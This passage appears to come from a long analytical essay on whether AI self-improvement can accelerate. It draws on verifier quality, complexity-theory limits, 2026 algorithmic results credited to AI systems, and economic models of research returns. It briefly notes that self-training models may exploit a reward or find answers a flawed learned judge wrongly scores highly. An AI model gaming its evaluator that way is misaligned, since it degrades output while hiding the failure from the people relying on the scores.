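Liu and colleagues describe this levelling off as an inherent upper bound on self-improvement, but the formula is a lower bound on accuracy, so the model may keep improving after the guaranteed accuracy stops rising. The result therefore shows that a loop can be at least this fast under the stated conditions, but it does not cap the speed or the final accuracy. It also assumes that, apart from the share γ, no question is much harder for the model than the average one. This assumption excludes many of the problems that would matter most to a self-improving system.

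Ordering questions from easy to hard can help a model with harder problems. Liu and colleagues prove that this order gives a better guarantee than a fixed mixture if difficulty rises in moderate steps and each round has enough questions. The effect could be large. Suppose a solution has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 71 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It then produces a complete solution about once in 7 × 10^14 tries, which would take 2,000 years at a billion tries a day. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 90 per cent, the model produces a solution once in 38,000 tries, or about every three seconds.

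### The gap between generating and verifying

These loops depend on a *generation-verification gap*, meaning the system must be better at recognising good answers than at producing them. The quality of the verifier determines how much of this gap the model can use.

Suppose a model is right once in 1,000 tries, and a verifier passes every right answer and 1 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 answers, 100 right and 999 wrong ones pass, so only 9 per cent of the training data is correct. If the verifier's mistakes are random and each new model reproduces the accepted answers exactly, accuracy rises to 9 per cent after one round, 91 per cent after two and 99.9 per cent after three. But if the verifier always passes the same wrong answers, the second round removes none of them, and accuracy stays at 9 per cent. The verifier has the same initial error rate in both cases, but only consistent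 mistakes limit how accurate the model can become. Li and colleagues make the same distinction between random disagreement, which tends to cancel out during training, and systematic bias, which accumulates.

A model can also grade its own answers. In R-Zero, one part of the system invents mathematics problems and another answers each one several times, with the most common answer counted as correct. Wang, Li and colleagues ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on a model with 4 billion parameters in *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026). Accuracy on separate problems with known answers peaked in round 4, levelled off, and began to decline in round 9.

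They also trained a small language model on each round's data and measured how much harder the next round's data was to predict. By round 3 the difference had fallen to about zero, which suggests that the system was no longer generating much new material. They list other explanations, including a shrinking gap between generation and verification, loss of diversity, and exploitation of the reward. The experiment shows that this loop ran out of useful material, but it doesn't show that a loop with a better verifier would.

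### What self-play adds

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level by playing against itself, starting from the rules and using no human games. What it learned took megabytes to store, yet in Shannon's sense its practice games added no information to the rules. The rules of Go already determine the best move in every position, so a reasoner with unlimited computation could work out perfect play without practice games. Likewise, a proof checker's verdicts add no information if a model already has the axioms and the rules of inference.

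Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, resolve this by limiting the learner's computation. They consider every program that can predict some data within a time limit, and choose the one that minimises

length of the program + bits still needed to specify the data

The length of this program is the data's *epiplexity*, the structure that a learner with that much computation can extract. The remaining bits look random to the learner. For example, a tiny program that predicts nothing might leave a million bits to specify, while a 50,000-bit program leaves 700,000. If no program gives a total below 750,000 bits, the epiplexity is 50,000 bits.

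Computation can increase both quantities, even when it follows fixed rules. A secure random-number generator can turn a 256-bit seed into a million bits. Their Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits, but to a learner that cannot break the generator, they look like a million random bits with almost no structure. Self-play produces more useful data because its games contain patterns that a player can learn and reuse.

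Finzi and colleagues tested this difference with cellular automata, rows of cells that change according to simple fixed rules. They trained language models to predict a row after 48 steps. The models quickly learned the periodic pattern that one rule produced. They made no progress on a second rule because its output looked random, but they kept improving on a third as they used more computation. All three rules are about equally simple, so generating more data doesn't guarantee that there is more to learn.

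Epiplexity explains why the data-processing inequality does not prevent learning from self-play, but it does not show how much a system can learn that way. Assuming that certain functions are hard to invert, Finzi and colleagues prove that some data have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's size. For a billion bits of data, that logarithm is only about 30 bits, far below the megabytes that AlphaZero stored. High epiplexity also does not mean that the structure in the data is useful for another task.

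### Ceilings and speed limits

The closed-loop result implies a limit on how well a model can do on tasks that depend on unknown facts about the world, such as the melting point of the alloy. However much text the model generates, it cannot learn more about those facts than its existing data imply. If it can run experiments, this limit goes away, but its speed of improvement is still limited by how much each result reveals and how quickly results arrive.

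In Go, formal mathematics and programming tasks with complete specifications, the rules determine which answers are right. Coverage and computation limit the speed of improvement, because the system has to find a correct answer before it can learn from it. The ceiling in Go is perfect play, but the results on self-generated data do not show how close a learner can get to it. If correct answers are so rare that finding one would take thousands of years, the system in practice stops improving until easier problems or a better search method make correct answers more common.

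When the only verifier is a learned judge, as with the quality of an essay or the promise of a research idea, the judge's consistent mistakes can limit how good the model eventually becomes. With more computation, the model reaches that limit sooner and may then get worse, as it finds more answers that the judge wrongly scores highly. People can raise the limit by correcting the judge, but progress then depends on how fast they can do so.

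AI research includes all these kinds of task. A program can check within seconds whether rewritten code gives the same results and runs faster, so a model can learn a great deal about such work from its own attempts. There is also a reliable test of whether a new training method still works in a model 100 times larger, but each test may take weeks and a large share of a laboratory's computers. There is no quick test of which research direction will matter in two years.

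## What computational complexity rules out

A system that has all the information it needs must still compute the answer, and for some problems this takes an enormous number of steps. Computational complexity theory studies how that number grows with the size of the problem. Its hardness results cover every program, including any that a superintelligent system might write, so they seem to set an upper bound on self-improvement.

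The class P contains the problems that a fast program can solve, where "fast" means that the number of steps grows as a power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions a fast program can check. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast program for it would yield a fast program for every problem in NP. One example is finding the shortest tour of n cities, for which the best known methods take roughly 2^n steps. Most theorists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that no NP-hard problem has a fast program, but nobody had proved this by late November 2026.

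Yampolskiy argues in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* that if P ≠ NP, some kinds of problem will always be only approximately solvable, and better solutions to them will come from more hardware, not higher intelligence. The table shows why hardness matters by giving the largest problem a system can solve in 10^12 steps and the largest it can solve in the same time after becoming a million times faster.

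| Steps needed | Largest n before | Largest n after |
|---|---|---|
| n | 10^12 | 10^18 |
| n² | 1 million | 1 billion |
| n³ | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 2^n | 39 | 59 |

If progress in AI depended on exactly solving ever larger problems that take 2^n steps at size n, each million-fold gain in speed would raise the largest solvable n by only about 20. Exponential growth in speed would then produce only linear progress.

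### Ceilings and worst cases

A hardness result limits how efficient a program can be, but not how quickly a system can improve its current program to that limit. For example, any program that sorts a billion items by comparing pairs needs about 30 billion comparisons in the worst case. A crude program that makes n² comparisons for n items needs 10^18, so it could be improved by a factor of up to about 33 million. The theorem doesn't determine how long it would take to find the better program.

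Some tasks leave no room for improvement. Yampolskiy's example is checkers, which researchers have solved, so nobody can play better than the solution does. AI research has no known solution of this kind.

Most hardness results also concern the worst case. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network of three artificial neurons can fit a given set of examples. Laboratories can still train networks with billions of weights because they need weights that work well on the data they have, not a method that finds perfect weights for every possible dataset.

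Yampolskiy also cites results showing that re-solving a problem after a small change can be as hard as solving it from scratch. In the worst case, knowing the shortest tour of 1,000 cities does not make it easy to find the shortest tour of 1,001. But inserting the new city into the old tour where it adds the least distance usually gives a good tour almost at once. The difficulty of finding the optimum need not stop a system that builds each round of improvement on the last, because each round only has to find something better than what the system already has.

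### Programs that are already optimal

In 1973 Leonid Levin described *universal search*, a method that, in one sense, no redesign can beat by more than a constant factor. It works for any problem whose solutions are easy to check. It runs all possible programs side by side, gives each program of L bits a share of 2^(−L) of the computing time, and checks every output until one is right. If some program of L bits would find and check a solution in t steps, universal search takes about 2^L × t steps. The factor 2^L does not depend on the size of the problem, so universal search stays within a constant factor of the best program as problems grow.

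The constant is about a million for a 20-bit program and about 10^301 for a 1,000-bit program, which is 125 characters of code. A computer that had performed 10^18 steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed only about 4 × 10^35 steps.

Universal search also needs a way to check solutions. Yampolskiy points out that this would be a problem in a search for better AI designs, because under Rice's theorem no procedure can determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, such as being very intelligent.

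In 2002 Marcus Hutter published an algorithm that does not need easily checked solutions and reduces the multiplying factor to 5. It spends part of its time listing formal proofs, looking for any that show that some program solves the problem within a certain time. It spends most of the rest running the program with the best proven time limit so far. For an input x, its running time is at most

5 × t(x) + d × s(x) + c

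where t(x) is the proven time limit of any correct program, s(x) is the time needed to calculate that limit, and d and c are constants that depend on the program. The fixed cost c grows exponentially with the length of the proof, so a proof of 1,000 bits already costs more than 2^1000 steps. Any run long enough to make this cost negligible would never finish.

Programmers have therefore had little left to gain since 2002 in how running time grows with input size, on problems where such proofs exist. Software has still improved enormously, because this measure ignores the constants that determine whether a program finishes in a second or runs for longer than the age of the universe.

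Hutter's guarantee covers only programs with proven time limits, and this restriction matters because some problems have no fastest program. In 1967, Manuel Blum showed how to construct such a problem for any chosen speed-up, such as cutting t steps to log t. For every program that solves the problem, another is faster by at least that much on all but finitely many inputs. A third program is faster than the second, and so on forever. A system working on such a problem could keep improving without approaching a limit. But Blum designed these problems for the proof, and his theorem gives no general method for finding the faster programs. The speed-up may also fail on every input small enough to matter in practice.

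### Why Kolmogorov complexity does not measure ability

Yampolskiy also cites Matt Mahoney's proof that the nth program in a series of self-rewrites has a Kolmogorov complexity of at most order log n, so a million rewrites add only about 20 bits. The reasoning is the same as in Yudkowsky's example of the isolated program. Yampolskiy infers that a self-improving system could gain very little knowledge in practice.

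The proof is sound, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every possible game is short, because it needs little more than the rules, but it would never finish choosing its first move. If it rewrote itself into a program that chooses good moves within seconds, it would improve enormously while adding close to zero complexity. A file of a million random bits, by contrast, has a complexity of about a million bits but no ability.

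The bound also requires a closed system that follows fixed rules. One megabyte of experimental results can add as many as 8 million bits, and even random changes add some, as mutations do in Chaitin's model of evolving programs.

Yampolskiy also offers a short proof that self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem. If it could rewrite itself into a program that can, the rewriting would be part of a solution, so the original program could solve the problem, contradicting the assumption. This works only if "can solve" includes problems solved by any program the original might eventually turn itself into. By that definition, the two programs are equally capable even if the original takes a million years and the rewritten version takes a second.

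### Limits that fell in 2026

Many hardness results assume that no algorithm can do much better than the known ones on some well-studied problem. In October 2026, AI systems disproved several of these assumptions.

Theorists had assumed that no program could lower the exponent in the running time of either 3SUM or all-pairs shortest paths. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths is the problem of finding the distance between every two points in a network, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps for n points. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it.

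If the new and old algorithms had equal constant factors, the new exponent for 3SUM would save 1.6 per cent of the steps on an input of one billion numbers. Halving the steps would take an input of about 10^376 numbers. But Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the new algorithms' constant factors "enormous", so the old methods are almost certainly still faster at any practical size.

How the result spread is more relevant to the speed of research, because it shows that one discovery can remove many apparent limits. Theorists had linked these problems through *reductions*, which convert one problem into another. A reduction shows that the second problem is at least as hard as the first, but it also means that any fast program for the second can be used to solve the first. Claude's algorithm solves a problem about triangles in networks, and existing reductions turned it into faster algorithms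 for many other problems, such as comparing tree-shaped data and packing a knapsack.

Later that month OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the *exponential time hypothesis*. According to this hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero, where 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for n variables to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that the exponent in OpenAI's algorithm grows more slowly than n, in proportion to n log log n / √(log n). This also refutes a stronger version of the hypothesis, known as SETH. The algorithm does not improve on known methods for the tour of n cities, because converting that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

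The discovery was fast but brought no practical gain. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that a computer could store. On formulas that have a solution, Levin's universal search had been equally fast since 1973, apart from a constant factor, but nobody knew it.

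Of the limits that have lost their support, the most relevant to AI training concerns *attention*, the operation by which a transformer relates each token of a text to the others. In 2023 Josh Alman and Zhao Song showed that, if SETH holds and the numbers involved are large enough, no program can compute attention accurately in much less than n² steps for n tokens. Because SETH is false, their argument no longer establishes this limit, although the limit may still hold. Alman and Vassilevska Williams add that a conditional limit on dynamic attention, where the program must update the result as its inputs change, has also lost its support.

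Engineers had sped up attention even while these limits seemed secure. FlashAttention, a method from 2022, still takes about n² steps but runs several times faster than earlier programs because it moves less data between a chip's memories.

### Limits that AI proved

Other proofs from the same autumn established limits. On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture implies that, for a wide range of optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives.

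One of these problems is Max Cut, in which the points of a network must be divided into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. The standard method guarantees about 87.8 per cent of the maximum. If P ≠ NP, no fast program can guarantee 88 per cent, however intelligent its designer. OpenAI's paper also proves such limits without using the conjecture, according to the theorist Dana Moshkovitz, quoted by Aaronson on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*.

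Approximation therefore does not always avoid hardness. Some tasks in AI research, such as laying out a chip or dividing work among processors, resemble Max Cut. A self-improving system may be unable to find a fast method with a better guarantee for these tasks, but in practice programs often get much closer to the optimum than the guarantee requires.

On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It concerns the *permanent* of a matrix, which is the determinant formula with every minus sign changed to a plus. The determinant of an n × n matrix can be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that grows as a power of n, but no power of n is enough for the permanent. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives Anthropic's lower bound as exponential in (log n)^(4/3), while the best known method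 takes about 2^n steps. If the unspecified constant in the exponent is 1, the lower bound for a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix is about 520,000 steps, fewer than the matrix's 1,000,000 entries.

Training an AI system hardly ever involves computing permanents, so this limit barely affects it. The proof matters more as a step towards showing that P ≠ NP, a conjecture in which Aaronson's confidence rose from 95 to 96 per cent. Proving P ≠ NP would prove the premise of Yampolskiy's argument, but it would not show that a ceiling on self-improvement limits how fast an AI system approaches that ceiling.

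Training consists largely of multiplying matrices, and on 24 November OpenAI proved a limit on how fast this can be done. The textbook method for two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and many researchers expected that it could eventually come arbitrarily close to 2. In October, OpenAI showed that 9/4 was achievable, and Shpilka (2026) explains that result in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports the November proof that the exponent cannot go below 9/4.

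The new proof also gives a minimum number of operations for every matrix size. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that any method for multiplying two n × n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. The computer-checked part of the proof covers the exponent but not the factor of one half. For n = 4,096, the textbook method takes 69 billion multiplications and the minimum is 67 million, so no method can reduce the number by more than a factor of 1,024. Strassen's method already reduces it by a factor of about five.

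This is a true upper bound on the total gain from one route to faster training. It allows ten doublings, about as many as the 700-fold rise in algorithmic efficiency between 2019 and 2026, and a system could in principle achieve them in ten years or ten weeks. A companion result on the Fourier transform, a standard tool for analysing signals, allows a smaller gain. The usual method takes about N log N steps for N data points, and the true minimum is close to N √(log N). For a million points, that minimum is about 4.5 times smaller, ignoring constant factors.

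The bound on matrix multiplication applies to the number of operations, so it does not limit how many chips can work in parallel or how much each multiplication costs. It also covers only exact products of arbitrary matrices, and a better network may need fewer products or smaller matrices. The 700-fold gain did not come from a lower exponent, because laboratories still use essentially the textbook method to multiply matrices.

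## The economic model of research applied to AI

The 700-fold gain took a growing number of researchers seven years. Economists have a standard equation for how research turns into progress. By applying it to AI, people can try to estimate the exponent in the growth equations from data.

### Duplicated work and harder ideas

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to describe how research raises the productivity of a whole economy:

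dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ captures duplicated work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them are working on the same thing. The exponent β captures ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, the growth rate of A that the same researchers can achieve falls by 29 per cent each time A doubles, because they have already found the easier ideas.

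Growth can therefore stay steady only if the number of researchers, L, keeps rising. Dividing the equation by A gives a growth rate of δL^λ A^(−β), which stays constant when L^λ and A^β grow equally fast. A then doubles λ/β times whenever L doubles. During steady growth, cumulative research effort grows at the same rate as L, so λ/β also equals r, the returns to research.

### When AI does the research

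Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed amount of computation, C, and let A be algorithmic efficiency. Each time A doubles, an AI researcher needs half as much computation, so the same computers can run twice as many. The number of researchers is L = CA, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

This is the power law dA/dt = kA^p with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if p > 1, which happens when λ > β and therefore r > 1.

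Some authors use r for the exponent p instead of the ratio λ/β. The two are easy to confuse because both have a threshold of 1, but their other values differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.2, the ratio is 3 and the exponent is 1.4.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the threshold with an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, and each doubling also doubles the number of researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second needs six papers from two researchers and the third needs 18 from four, so the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both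 cases, but growth accelerates only in the second, where the number of researchers rises faster than the number of papers needed per doubling. The returns to research are about 0.6 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

### Ten doublings on either side of the threshold

Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows the total time for different numbers of doublings, assuming the first takes a month and β is 0.5.

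| Doublings | λ = 0.6 (r = 1.2) | λ = 0.5 (r = 1) | λ = 0.4 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 months | 10 months | 14 months |
| 20 | 11 months | 20 months | 3.5 years |
| 50 | 14.5 months | 4.2 years | 36 years |
| infinitely many | 15 months | never | never |

Whether r is above the threshold determines the long-run outcome. Efficiency reaches infinity in one column of the table, while 50 doublings take decades in another. The threshold matters much less over the first ten doublings, which raise efficiency about 1,000-fold. Even with r at 0.8, AI would take 14 months to exceed the gain made from 2019 to 2026.

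The length of the first doubling matters more than r over this range. If the first doubling takes six months instead of one, ten doublings take nearly four years with r at 1.2 and seven years with r at 0.8. Knowing r does not help predict the length of the first doubling, which depends on δ and C.

### Estimates from other industries

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared progress in several industries with the research effort behind it. To measure effort, they divided spending on research by the wage of a highly educated worker, which gives an effective number of researchers. They assumed that λ is 1, so r is simply 1/β. The table uses values of β from the 2017 working paper of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*

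| What improved | β | r |
|---|---|---|
| Density of computer chips, 1971–2014 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Sales of listed US companies that do research, over three decades | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Productivity of the US economy, 1930–2015 | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| US wheat yields, 1969–2009 | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| US corn yields, 1969–2009 | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 |

Ideas can become harder to find even in a field with a high r, so it is easy to read too much into the paper's title. Doubling the density of chips took 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Yet chips have the highest r in the table, because their density grew by about 35 per cent a year while the number of researchers grew by about 7 per cent. If AI software had the same r as chips, self-improvement would accelerate strongly, whereas with the r of wheat, progress would slow sharply.

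The *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) adjusts for wages in two other ways. These give a β of about 2.5 for the US economy, which raises r to 0.4, but r for chips stays at 0.2.

A deeper problem is that these researchers may not have caused the progress. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) fitted Jones's equation to the US data for 1948 to 2014, allowing for random variation and estimating λ from the data. They estimated r at about 0.25, close to the estimate by Bloom and colleagues. But productivity and the number of researchers had risen so closely together that 67 years of data were worth only about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. The data could not even rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that adding researchers made no difference. The low r for the economy is therefore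 reliable only if we assume that this research drove productivity.

### Estimates from software

Erdil and colleagues had their best software data for Stockfish, a free chess program. They converted its rise in Elo rating between 2013 and 2024 into how much less computation it needed to play at a fixed strength. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the project's main testing platform. This gave an estimate for r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, slightly below the threshold of 1 but not by enough to rule out a value above it.

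A simpler method would have given a very different estimate of r. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the tests by 23 per cent, and dividing the first rate by the second gives 2.4. This method works if both have grown steadily for a long time. Otherwise it can be badly wrong. A team that never grows will still find some improvements, and dividing by its growth rate of zero would make r appear infinite.

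The other fields had much less data. For each, Erdil and colleagues combined a single measured rate of progress with the number of people publishing papers on the subject. They started from a very wide range of possible values of r and narrowed it using that one observation.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
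| Reinforcement learning (data needed), 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems (SAT), 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

SAT solvers have the highest r, although they improved much more slowly than computer vision, because their number of authors doubled only about every eight years, compared with every 13 months in computer vision. The estimates therefore depend heavily on which authors are counted. If many of the new authors in computer vision contributed little to the leading methods, useful effort grew more slowly than the count and the true r is higher than estimated. Growth in computing power may also explain some of the progress attributed to people, in which case the true r is lower.

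Even if r were known precisely, the speed would remain uncertain, because the rate of acceleration also depends on λ. For computer vision, the 90 per cent range for λ runs from 0.3 to 6. If r is 1.4 and the first doubling takes one month, ten doublings take almost eight months with λ at 0.3 and about six weeks with λ at 6.

### Adjusting the estimates for AI research

All these figures describe human researchers, most of whom had more computing power every year. Eth and Davidson tried to convert them into an r for AI systems that do all the research on fixed hardware. They started from the 1.4 for computer vision, then allowed for two kinds of progress that it leaves out. One is improvement after the main training run, such as better prompts and scaffolds. The other is new capabilities, as opposed to old ones achieved with less computing power. Each might double r, so their best guess was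 1 to 4. They reduced this to between 0.5 and 2 because fixed hardware would limit experiments.

Davidson and Houlden made the adjustments one at a time for the simulation in Forethought's later report.

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes AI more capable (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Improvements after training (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Computation for experiments stops growing | 3 |
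| Researchers get no larger computers on which to find easy ideas (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns fall further before AI can do all the research | 1.2 |

The factor of 9/16 comes from two measurements of progress in image recognition. Efficiency doubled every 9 months in data that included increasingly large systems, but only every 16 months when OpenAI measured it at a fixed level of performance.

Small changes to these steps can move the result across the threshold. For example, the factor of 2 for capability lies between 1.7, from toy experiments in machine learning, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. The result is about 1.0 with a factor of 1.7 and about 1.5 with a factor of 2.5. To allow for such errors, Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the result, which gives a probability of about 60 per cent that progress accelerates at first.

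### A simulation of the loop

The simulation starts when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast. Research effort combines AI labour, L, with computation for experiments, C, as L^α C^(1 − α). Since only L grows, λα takes the place of λ in Jones's equation, and the returns to research become λα/β. The median values are 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, which give an r of 1.2. (The formula also determines how far extra labour can make up for scarce computation, which the section on compute bottlenecks takes up.)

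The first major input is the *initial speed-up*, the factor by which software progress accelerates as soon as AI takes over. A survey of five AI researchers implied a factor of 10 or 28, depending on how the question was worded. Jones's equation gives 15. Having 30 times as many researchers makes progress only 2.8 times as fast, because they duplicate some work, and having them think 30 times as fast makes it another 5.5 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32, with a lower median of 8, because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easier improvements.

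Another input is the distance to the limits of software. The simulation lowers r by the same amount with every doubling, so it reaches zero at the limit. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the initial AI researchers takes between a hundred and a million times as much computation as a human brain uses while growing up. To estimate how far an ideal learner could surpass the brain, they then multiply factors such as 3 to 300 for better learning material and 3 to 30 for a better learning algorithm. Altogether, efficiency could improve by a factor of between 10^6 and 10^16. They treat each factor of ten as one year of AI progress at the recent rate.

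If r starts at 1.2 and the distance is the median 10^11, r falls below 1 after efficiency has risen about 70-fold. Progress then continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

The simulation draws many combinations of inputs at random from these ranges and calculates how much progress each produces. A "year of progress" includes the gains from both software and computing power at recent rates. Since Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, three years of progress from software alone requires six years of software improvements at the recent rate.

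This makes it possible to check how much of the result comes from the feedback loop. If the initial speed-up is eightfold and the pace then stays constant, the first year brings four years of progress. Three years of progress in one year would need at least a sixfold speed-up, which has a 60 per cent probability under the assumed distribution. The table's last column gives the results of this simpler calculation, which has no acceleration, slowdown or limit.

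| AI progress | Probability in the simulation | Probability if the pace stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth in one year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years' worth in one year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years' worth in four months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years' worth in four months | 12% | 0% |

The one-year probabilities mostly reflect the judgement about the initial speed-up. They are almost the same without feedback, because acceleration in some runs roughly offsets slowdown in others. Feedback matters much more for short bursts. Without it, one of the probabilities would be half as large and the other would be zero.

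Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which training runs have to get shorter as progress speeds up. The results changed by at most two percentage points. But this version lets developers use about one in six software doublings to shorten training, without limit, so it doesn't test what would happen if each round of improvement had a minimum length, as Ord expects.

### Guesses as inputs

Critics object that equations and simulated probabilities make what are largely guesses look rigorous. The distance to the limits of software is the clearest example of such a guess. Known physics gives no reason to think a 30-fold maximum improvement in learning algorithms is more plausible than a million-fold one. If the total distance were 10^30 instead of 10^11, an r that started at 1.2 would stay above 1 until efficiency had risen 100,000-fold, rather than 70-fold. The estimate of the initial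 speed-up also depends partly on the opinions of five people.

Davidson accepts much of this, but replies that the uncertainty is real and would remain if he dropped the equations, which take only a few lines of code and let anyone substitute other inputs. He also argues that the estimates are somewhat informative, because several of the possible advantages over the brain have identifiable causes, such as the short time a human has to learn, and because gains of 10^10 or more would be very large by historical standards. But he concedes that his range for the limits was probably too narrow. Forethought's report calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and gives the exact numbers little weight.

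The reply is reasonable as a defence of writing the assumptions down, but it doesn't make the probabilities more reliable. A wider range for the limits would mainly raise the chance of the most extreme outcomes. The chance of three years' progress in one year would change less, since even the nearest limit in the simulation is six years away. That figure is more exposed to errors in the initial speed-up, which laboratories can begin to measure as AI takes over more of their research. (A later section covers the attempts made in 2026.)

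### Efficiency and intelligence

Jones's equation has a single variable for technology, A, so every improvement in AI has to count as a rise in A. In the simplest version, a thousandfold rise means that the same computers can run a thousand times as many copies of the same AI researcher, but the copies are no more intelligent than before. A thousand average mathematicians may fail to find a proof that one exceptional mathematician would find.

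Davidson and Houlden try to account for gains in intelligence by converting them into additional copies. If a more capable AI speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would, they count the improvement as one doubling of software. This keeps the equation simple, but someone has to estimate how many copies each improvement is equivalent to, and that number may change as AI surpasses human researchers. The simulation also cannot represent an ability that no number of weaker copies could match.

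They also estimated r for efficiency alone. The figure of 1.4 for computer vision concerns the cost of training a system, whereas the number of copies depends on the cost of running it, which may fall more slowly. After allowing for this and for other ways to make AI cheaper to run, they estimated r at between 1 and 2 and concluded that acceleration was still fairly likely. But they did not apply the later reductions for fixed hardware and falling returns, which lowered their main estimate from 4 to 1.2. The same reductions would lower the efficiency-only estimate to between 0.3 and 0.6, well below the threshold. Their case for acceleration therefore depends heavily on how many extra copies a gain in capability is worth.

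## Deriving research returns from a model of search

Almost every estimate of r, the returns to research, comes from data on human researchers. Deriving r from a model of how research works might better predict what happens once AI does the research, and Yudkowsky called for such models in his report. The best-known attempt treats each new idea as a random draw and assumes that people use only the best idea found so far.

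In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) built such a model to explain trends in research, patents and productivity. US inventors were receiving about as many patents a year as before, although the number of researchers had grown enormously. In the model, researchers draw techniques from a probability distribution, and a technique earns a patent only if it sets a record by beating all earlier ones. The shape of the distribution doesn't affect how often records occur, because each of the first N draws is equally likely to be the best. The Nth draw therefore sets a record with probability 1/N. A thousand draws produce about 7.5 records on average, and a million only 14.4. Records arrive at a steady rate only if the total number of draws grows exponentially.

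### How the best idea improves

The size of the records depends on the distribution's *tail*, which contains the exceptionally good draws. Jones (2022) proves in *Recipes and Economic Growth* that, for almost any continuous distribution, the best of N draws lies near the level that a single draw has a 1-in-N chance of exceeding.

A *Pareto* distribution has a thick tail, in which a draw exceeds x with probability x^(−α). If Z is the best draw, setting N × Z^(−α) equal to 1 gives

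Z = N^(1/α)

When α is 2, a hundred times as many draws make the best idea ten times as good. An exponential distribution has a thinner tail, in which a draw exceeds x with probability e^(−x), so

Z = ln N

A hundred times as many draws then add 4.6 units to the best idea, whether it stood at 5 or at 500.

*A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994), an earlier version of the model, proves that only a Pareto distribution produces records that improve on the previous best by the same average percentage, however good that was. With α at 2, for example, one record in four is at least twice as good as the previous best. With an exponential tail, the average record adds one unit, which is a smaller percentage gain as the previous best rises.

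Whether the tail is exponential or Pareto depends partly on the scale used to measure quality. If the quality of chess programs has an exponential tail in Elo points, it has a Pareto tail in playing strength, because Elo is a logarithm of strength.

### When AI makes the draws

Suppose Z is algorithmic efficiency, A, and research effort is the number of draws. With a Pareto tail, A doubles 1/α times each time the cumulative number of draws doubles, so r = 1/α. In Jones's equation for research, this corresponds to λ = 1 and β = α.

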